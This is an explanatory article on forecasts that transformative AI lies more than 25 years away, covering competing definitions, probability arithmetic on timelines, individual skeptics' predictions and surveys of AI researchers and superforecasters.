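# The case that transformative AI is more than 25 years away

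## What does it mean to say that transformative AI is more than 25 years away?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to never, and the heads of the leading AI companies are near the early end. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reported in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful systems within two to three years, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level general AI within three to five. Other forecasters, including some economists and computer scientists, think AI will not transform the world within the next 25 years, which from late 2026 means before about 2051. What they mean depends on the event they have in mind and how unlikely they think it is,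 and people who agree on the words "not within 25 years" often differ on both.

### The terms, from the easiest bar to the hardest

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Holden Karnofsky gave the background to his grant-making organisation's plan to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. Besides the short definition, which compares the transition AI would bring about with the two revolutions, he gave a longer one that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI could become able to do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could become able to do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or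 autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition. The test about jobs concerns only what AI could do, so AI might pass it while the economy had changed little. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the long definition would quite likely meet the short one, but neither strictly implies the other.

Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change he had in mind. In a later note, Open Philanthropy attributes this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes something much smaller. On the note's chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the original industrial revolution far exceeds the Black Death, the world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. A technology that mattered only as much as the computer would therefore not count as transformative.

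The comparison also leaves the date of arrival open. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to trigger change on this scale. Historical transitions also take generations. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most of them still lay ahead. Dating transformative AI from when its effects are settled therefore gives an earlier year than dating it from when they occur. The research group Epoch AI uses an even earlier marker. Its definition, quoted in the forum post *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, covers AI that would cause such a change "if deployed widely", so a system that never left the laboratory could qualify.

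Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's definition, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how one interprets words like "most". In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Under a loose enough definition, he could be right even if nothing like an industrial revolution had happened.

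Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same paper defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Other surveys use nearly the same name for a lower threshold. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

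Respondents expect HLMI decades before full automation of labour, although the two ought to arrive at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks. In the latest round of the same survey series, which the Hungarian business site Portfolio describes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and the automation of every occupation an even chance by 2098. Only the HLMI date falls within the 25-year window.

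Explosive growth means that the world economy grows by about 30% a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require that gross world product in some year exceed 130% of its highest earlier value, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. At 30% a year the economy doubles in less than three years, compared with about 34 years at 2.07%, the historical trend that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses. AI could cause such growth because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI can stand in for workers, the economy can build more AI to do their work. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will occur by the end of the century.

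Transformative AI is the easiest of these thresholds to meet in terms of the range of abilities a machine needs, because far surpassing humans in a few important fields, such as scientific research, might be enough. AGI comes next, then HLMI, then full automation of labour. Explosive growth is the hardest, since it requires broad ability as well as the chips, power stations and permissions to use it. The ranking is not strict. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone, which would be a transformation without explosive growth before it.

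### Expecting AGI in 15 years and a new economy in 40

Transformative AI needs less ability than AGI but could still arrive later, because the transformation itself can take a long time after the machine exists. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages: first a system with the capability exists somewhere, then firms build it into widely used products and workflows, and finally productivity, labour markets or national security measurably shift. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

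Someone can expect AGI within 25 years and still think transformative AI is more than 25 years away. They could consistently expect AGI around 2041 and a transformed economy around 2066 if they had a reason for the gap, such as regulation, slow reorganisation of firms or work that only people can do. The survey by Grace and colleagues leaves room for a gap of that length. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. If HLMI came in 2041, those figures would imply a 20% chance that the speed-up had not happened by 2071.

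### Unlikely, later than even odds, or never

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is most informative as a cumulative probability, which gives the chance that AI will have reached that level by each year. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives such a forecast for AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 (his median year) and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers every later date and the possibility that AGI never comes.

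On a curve like this, "unlikely within 25 years" means that the line is still low in 2051. "Median beyond 25 years" means only that the line is still under 50% then, so a forecast of 45% qualifies, though few people would call a 45% risk unlikely. "Never" means that the line stays at zero, a claim that usually rests on philosophy. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes to John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that intelligence arises only from biological evolution, which would rule out AGI permanently. Forecasters who expect a long wait seldom need such a strong premise.

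The forecast can be strong, meaning that transformative AI has at most a few percent chance of arriving within 25 years, or moderate, meaning that the chance is below one half. (Fisher and Severini use "strong" skeptics for people who reject long-range prediction altogether or deny that machine intelligence is possible.) Someone can hold the moderate form and still take AI very seriously. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and treated that as grounds for a major programme of grants. A person could accept the 10% figure and still think arrival before 2051 less likely than not.

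A simple model shows how much the two forms differ. Suppose that each year, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance *p* of arriving. The chance that it does not arrive within 25 years is then (1 − *p*)^25, so the chance that it does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25.

| Chance in each year | Chance within 25 years | Years until arrival is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1% | about 1,700 |
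| 0.2% | 5% | about 350 |
| 1% | 22% | 69 |
| 2.7% | 50% | 25 |

Someone who thinks the yearly chance is 1% is well within the moderate form. To get the total down to 1%, they would have to put the yearly chance at an average of one in 2,500 up to 2051, including years in the 2040s when researchers will be working with tools nobody has yet seen. An argument that transformative AI faces serious obstacles can be enough to support the moderate form, but the strong form needs something close to a demonstration that every route to it is blocked or very slow, including routes nobody has thought of.

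In real timelines, the chance varies from year to year. Hastings-Woodhouse reports a common view that it will drop after about 2030, because spending on computing cannot keep growing much past that point. A forecaster might give 4% a year for five years and 0.25% a year afterwards, which also comes to 22% over 25 years. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2031, this forecaster would give about 6% for the next 25 years, which is close to the strong form, while a forecaster with a constant yearly chance would still give 22%.

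### A window that moves

The year meant by "twenty-five years away" depends on when the forecast is made. A forecast from 2023 about 2043 covers twenty years and stops eight years short of 2051. If the forecaster gave transformative AI a 1% chance by 2043, the constant-chance model implies about 0.05% a year, or roughly 1.3% from now to 2051. That is only slightly higher, but the model gives every year the same chance. For anyone who expects AI to keep improving, the years from 2044 to 2051 are the likeliest in the window, and the old forecast left them out. It also took no account of anything that happened after 2023. Its author could consistently stand by 1% for 2043 without giving the same estimate for 2051.

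A consistent forecaster can also look evasive because the 25-year window moves. Someone who gives transformative AI a 2.7% chance of arriving each year will, in 2026, put the median arrival date at 2051. If it has not arrived by 2036, they will put the median at 2061, even though their yearly estimate has not changed.

### Three claims behind one forecast

People who expect a long wait get there by different routes, and evidence against one route may leave another untouched.

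The capability claim is that AI will not become capable enough in time, whatever method is used. Relevant evidence includes measurements of how well AI systems do long, messy tasks, as well as limits on chips, electricity and data. Even if the claim is true, it does not entirely rule out transformative AI within 25 years, because on Karnofsky's definition systems well short of AGI could still transform the world through a few fields.

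The method claim is that today's techniques, chiefly large language models and the training built around them, will not lead to AGI. The relevant evidence is whether these systems' known failings shrink or persist as developers enlarge and refine them. The claim implies a long timeline only if the missing ideas will also take decades to find. Many researchers appear to accept the claim without accepting that further premise. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, which the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The sample is small, and some of those who gave both answers may think the breakthrough has already happened.

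The economic claim is that capable AI will change the economy slowly. The relevant evidence includes adoption rates, productivity statistics and the history of earlier technologies. New records on mathematics or programming tests have little bearing on it. Combining this claim with the capability claim requires a conditional probability, the chance that the economy is transformed given that AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving early enough to matter, and that if it does, the economy has a 40% chance of being transformed by 2051. Leaving aside transformation by narrower systems, the overall chance of a transformed economy by 2051 is 28%, so the forecaster can expect AGI and still hold the moderate form.

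## Who makes this forecast, and how confident are they?

Many people doubt that transformative AI is close, but few have estimated the probability that it arrives by mid-century, and even fewer have given an estimate low enough to support the strong form of the case. Some well-known skeptics who name a year expect human-level AI well within 25 years. Others have made no claims about anything later than the early 2030s.

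### Forecasts that reach past 2040

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance of transformative AGI by that year at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest and reached the figure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps in software, hardware and politics. Their estimates for single steps range from 16% to 95%. They count AI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This excludes a machine that could outthink every human scientist but cost more than the scientists' salaries, as well as a cheap system with gaps in its abilities. Either might still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, so the 0.4% is a strong forecast only about AI that can replace nearly all workers.

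The roboticist Rodney Brooks names far more distant dates. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of arriving. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. A year later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 2200 implies about a 10% chance of AGI in the next 25 years, and a median of 2300 implies about 6%, so even someone with the later median would not quite hold the strong form.

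The argument in that post supports a much earlier date than 2300. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that an AGI must be able to drive at least as well as a person, so AGI will take at least as long as fully autonomous driving, which puts its earliest arrival somewhere between 2049 and 2069. A reader objected in the comments that Urmson expected small deployments within five years and was describing how long the cars would take to spread. If the reader was right, Urmson's range doesn't set an earliest date for AGI. Brooks replied that those early cars would work only in limited areas, and that the range applied to cars that can drive anywhere.

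In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy that fitted them. He also writes that he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person in a survey. That cannot have been true of Ford's survey, in which 18 people answered and the average date was 2099. If everyone else had predicted a wait of at most a tenth of Brooks's 182 years, the average would have been no later than about 2045, so some of the others must also have expected a long wait.

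Brooks gives no probabilities in his latest statements. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he repeated that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that no robot in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050, will understand people as a six-year-old does. Read literally, these are near-certain denials, but they concern robots, and an AI that transformed chemistry from inside a data centre would not contradict them. In an essay published that August, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he added that the technologies that reshaped the economy, from domesticated animals to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. If the count starts in 2023, when he says large language models won general acceptance as the next big thing, they would not reshape the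 economy until after 2073. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the cycle, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that this time is different. The essay gives no date for AGI.

Brooks thus expects both the machines and their effects to take a long time. Whether Ege Erdil, co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, puts transformative AI more than 25 years away depends on which event counts as transformative. In 2025 his median for the automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or around 2045, with roughly a 30% chance within ten years. If the yearly chance implied for 2035 to 2045 continued afterwards, he would give close to 60% by 2051, which does not meet even the moderate form of the claim. But he and Besiroglu gave even odds to explosive growth by 2100, which implies less than a 50% chance before 2051. Erdil also reports that the economist William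 Nordhaus allows for a wait of more than 100 years. This is second-hand, and Nordhaus could still think a much shorter wait more likely.

### Skeptics who have not made this forecast

Several critics of current methods make some version of the method claim but don't forecast a long timeline, because they expect better methods fairly soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. Yet in October 2024, as Sarma and colleagues report, he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". He added that the distribution has a long tail, so he thinks it could take much longer but doesn't treat that as the most likely outcome. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, and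 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, have also criticised today's systems but named dates roughly a decade away or less.

Other skeptics forecast only the next few years. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. He could be right about those years whether AGI arrives by 2035 or after 2051. Confident denials of AGI by 2032 also leave the longer timeline open. One forum writer in 2025 put the chance at well under 0.1%, but also thought that a successor to large language models would come eventually and that nobody could say how long researchers would need to find it.

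Similarly, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his 2024 analysis of AI's effects to the following ten years and expressed doubt about forecasting any further, as Fisher and Severini note. His low estimates apply to the years up to 2034, and extending them to 2051 requires an assumption he declined to make. Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, which Fisher and Severini also cite, argues that AI is difficult to develop. Deriving a date from that argument would require an estimate of how fast researchers will overcome the difficulties.

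Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, come closer. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't give a probability, and "decades" could mean 2045 or 2075. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) counts Narayanan among the "responsible sceptics", along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI policy researcher Séb Krier. He says they doubt that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, quickly surpass the best humans at virtually everything and then transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone could think every stage will take five times as long as its proponents expect and still expect transformation in the 2040s. Williams shares much of this scepticism, but he thinks its best arguments are only about speed and scale, and that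 sceptics must allow that the other side might be right. A forecaster who accepts that will find it hard to put the probability of transformative AI within 25 years as low as a few percent.

The table lists each forecast's event and end year. "Neither" means that the forecast supports neither the strong nor the moderate form, because it gives an earlier date or does not extend to 2051.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | End year | Probability or median | Form |
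|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | 2043 | 0.4% | Strong, up to 2043 |
| Brooks | 2018, revised 2019 | AGI | None | Median 2200, then 2300 | Moderate |
| Brooks | July 2026 | Robot understands people as a six-year-old does | 2050 | "Not in my lifetime", no probability | Strong if read literally, for this event only |
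| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Widespread automation, then explosive growth | 2100 | About 50% | Moderate |
| Erdil | 2025 | Automation of remote work | 2035 | About 30%; median about 2045 | Neither |
| LeCun, in Sarma and colleagues | October 2024 | Human-level AI | None | Several years to a decade, with a long tail | Neither |
| Marcus | Predictions for 2026 | AGI | 2027 | Will not happen, no probability | Neither |
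| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Economic transformation | None | Decades, no probability | Unclear |

### Who moved in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, moved his AGI forecast closer during 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that his estimate went from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and then to 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine. But earlier in 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse had reported an estimate from him of three to five years, or 2028 to 2030, so his forecast moved later in December and has since moved back. Hassabis also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to give the exact year little weight.

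At least one group had lengthened its timeline shortly before. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how far AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. But early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Even the latest of these dates is about two decades before the 25-year window ends.

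Brooks has become more pessimistic about robots. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would give elderly people physical help with a range of tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, until 2028 at the earliest. He now thinks such robots are "much, much further away", because the research funding he had hoped for never came and nobody has solidly demonstrated even one of the tasks. He made a similar change for robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house. These revisions matter most for forecasts of AI that can do physical work, including forecasts of the full automation of labour. He did not change his dates for the dog and the six-year-old.

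### Three camps

In a paper RAND published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three types. Large language models drafted most of the paper's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current systems, together with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The paper's examples are Dario Amodei of Anthropic and *AI 2027*. Advocates of a paradigm shift think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI also needs substantial new ideas. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others think it could take until the 2050s or later. LeCun and Marcus belong to this camp, Marcus at its more skeptical end. Economic skeptics may hold almost any view about when AGI will exist, but they expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later, because of regulation,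 slow reorganisation of firms, shortages of robots and factories, or public opposition.

In two of these camps, people accept the same arguments but disagree about whether transformative AI is more than 25 years away. An advocate of a paradigm shift who expects AGI in 2040 and one who expects it in 2060 agree about the shortcomings of today's models but disagree about how quickly researchers will fix them. Economic skeptics likewise disagree about how long firms will take to change. Brooks does not fit neatly into any of the three camps, since he expects both research and deployment to be slow. Nor do Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose steps range from software to politics.

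### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is less about the technology than it appears. They contrast transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, with skeptics, who doubt that it can or will. They say three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. On the third, they think progress will accelerate if new ideas come faster than the obstacles that accumulate as technology grows more complex, and stagnate if the obstacles come faster. They argue that science cannot prove any answer to these questions, so people rely on their view of how technology has changed history.

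Their best example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of human progress, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves can look much alike before the bend, so the same data can support both, and Kurzweil says that they disagree only about when growth will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but use in the United States is now about 92%. He had presented the 72% figure as notional, and Fisher and Severini take the episode as a warning against assuming that history follows S-curves. They also warn against assuming that it follows exponentials.

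This account fits Brooks well. He bases his 50 years on the history of other technologies, and he answers suggestions that AI might spread faster by saying people always think so. The account fits Hassabis and the AI Futures Project less well. Hassabis grew more confident partly because of progress with AI agents, and the AI Futures Project changed its dates after revising an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Fisher and Severini also built their case from prominent debates, many about the Singularity, and philosophy plays a larger part in those debates than it would in a sample of working forecasters.

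Evidence can also settle some of these claims more easily than others. Sarma and colleagues propose testing the method claim by checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems that are truly new to them. They are less hopeful about settling the economic claim. Rapid adoption with little effect on productivity fits both the view that AI will always spread slowly and the view that it is in the early years of a transformation, as electricity once was. To choose between these views, people have little to go on except the history of earlier technologies and their own sense of how closely AI resembles them.

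Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of argument on the transformationalists, who must believe that machine intelligence is possible and that progress will keep accelerating. Skeptics who put the chance of transformation by 2051 at a few percent also have a case to make, because they must be nearly sure that innovation will not accelerate enough in the next 25 years. The historical record proves neither this nor Kurzweil's curve.

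## How does the forecast compare with surveys of experts and forecasters?

Surveys offer considerable support for the moderate form of the forecast and very little for the strong form. AI researchers as a group expect machines to be capable of every task well before 2051, but they don't expect every occupation to be automated until near the end of the century. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 put the chance of AGI by 2050, under a demanding definition, somewhat below 50%. Only superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) have given group estimates as low as a few percent for the whole period, and those estimates were for extraordinary economic growth.

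### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI venues almost identical questions about when they expect HLMI (machines that outdo people at every task), assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, the 738 in 2022 by 2059, and the 2,778 in 2023 by 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth round, conducted in December 2024. Portfolio reports that its respondents brought the date forward to 2042. The time until the 50% date therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The results came out only in September 2026, so they don't reflect the nearly two years of progress before publication.

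Survey dates have sometimes moved later. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an expert poll first published in short form in 2014. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey put the even chance at least eleven years later, and the AI Impacts surveys returned to the 2040–2050 range only in 2023. The two polls asked different people, which may explain some of the difference.

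AI Impacts asks another part of its sample about the full automation of labour. The researchers' date for a 50% chance of this was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. All three dates are well over 25 years away, so the researchers' forecasts for full automation support the moderate form of the case. The 2164 date was also fairly close to 2200, the date Rodney Brooks had given for AGI.

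Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap between the two latest dates. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may picture a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although machines are better at every task. But under the survey's definition, respondents were supposed to ignore adoption, and a congregation's preference for a human priest is largely a matter of adoption. The review also considers the possibility that respondents did not think carefully.

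Another answer from 2023 supports that suspicion. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2043. Yet the group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, which would include the tasks in AI research. Both forecasts could hold only if the chance of AI being able to do a researcher's job rose from 10% to at least 50% in four years. Since AI Impacts assigns questions at random, the mismatch probably comes almost entirely from the questions and the way analysts combine the answers, rather than from differences between the people who received them.

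It isn't obvious which answer deserves more trust. Someone who thinks about a particular job may notice obstacles they would miss when thinking about "every task", and if so, the later dates reflect more careful thought. 80,000 Hours prefers the question about tasks because it bears more directly on when AI could speed up science. That preference is reasonable, since AI may only need to automate a few fields to be transformative, but it doesn't show that the earlier date is right.

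The exact years also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Some are given the years and estimate the chance of arrival by each, while others are given the probabilities and estimate the years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. The resulting single curve summarises the forecasts of people who disagreed a lot, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

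### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, defends such rates as normal for such a large list. The median response rate was 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys that she cites, but the analysis led her to expect around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. She also describes three precautions: the 2023 invitation called the topic only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid respondents, and it looked up details of people who had not replied to see how they differed from those who had.

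Some differences between the respondents and the researchers invited make the survey's date too late. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If those researchers share their chief executives' views, their under-representation also makes the date later. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the date too early. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

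Even with a perfect sample, the respondents might not be good forecasters. 80,000 Hours points out that a person can publish on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. Grace herself asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues they are worth collecting because policy already relies on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

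### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, by contrast, are experienced in judging probabilities but usually know less about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants spent four months forecasting and debating, with incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that made others more accurate.

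The institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, to give the term a checkable meaning. The median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median expert gave 45.5% and 85%. Both medians for 2050 fit the moderate form, though the experts' only narrowly. The groups were small, with 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts, and only five of the experts specialised in the subject.

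Participants also forecast when a system would be able to pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, questions from many expert fields, programming problems like those set in job interviews, and learning an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The experts therefore put this system just inside the 25-year window and Bostrom's announcement just beyond it. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

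In the following months the institute sent participants another survey, this time without rewards or discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that causes an equally profound transformation, which is close to Open Philanthropy's idea of transformative AI. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070, and the median among the 59 experts was 25%. If the yearly chance were constant, the superforecasters' median would imply about 8% by 2051, not far above the strong form's figure.

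These superforecasters gave a lower chance for 2070 than the tournament's smaller group had given for 2050. Some of the difference may be because they were forecasting different events, since Bostrom could reasonably declare that AGI exists long before AI becomes cheap enough to replace workers. But forecasts ranging from 8% to 20% for roughly the same date show how much wording and setting can matter, even among experienced forecasters.

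The written rationales help explain why forecasters expected long waits. One team said its members disagreed mainly over whether to extrapolate from the impressive models of the previous year or two, or to give more weight to some 75 years in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Several forecasters relied on other people's forecasts. One team gave weight to the forecasting site Metaculus, and a rationale also mentioned AI Impacts' date of 2059. Agreement among several surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each group had reasoned separately.

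### What the 2026 panel's numbers imply

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecast of AGI from the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. In this forecast, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

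The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's even-odds year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These later figures are conditional on agreement before 2100, so one multiplies them by 80% to get an overall chance:

P(by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between the given points, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The median expert therefore thinks AGI is as likely as not by about 2057, rather than by 2050, which is close to the moderate form. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by that year and slightly more by 2051. Superforecasters expected a much longer wait than experts in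 the 2022 tournament, but a slightly shorter one on the 2026 panel.

The multiplication is only an approximation, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, as on the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. Other patterns of answers would put the median above 40%. The exact figure can't be calculated without the individual answers, though it would take a very odd pattern to bring it down to a few percent.

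This definition of AGI may also be stricter than that of transformative AI, since it requires a system to excel in every desk job. But a system could meet it and still replace almost nobody if it cost five times as much as a person. The panel addressed transformative AI more directly when it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

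Experts gave mean probabilities of 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, or 35% for an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater. The superforecasters' mean was 31.5%. These forecasts are for 2040, which leaves more than a decade of the 25-year window. If the experts would add another 15 percentage points for those years, they would no longer hold even the moderate form of the case. However, a minority with very high estimates can raise a mean well above the typical answer, which may be one reason why the experts' 35% exceeds the 20% implied for AGI by 2039.

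The panel has recently come to expect larger effects. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both in summer 2025 and in spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Panelists still disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier round in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

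### Predicting what other panelists will say

The institute asks about the panel's future verdict so that it can later score the forecasts. The forum writer titotal identified a problem with this approach in the panel's first report. The report gave the average expert's estimate of the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, and a footnote described this as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The institute had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose it.

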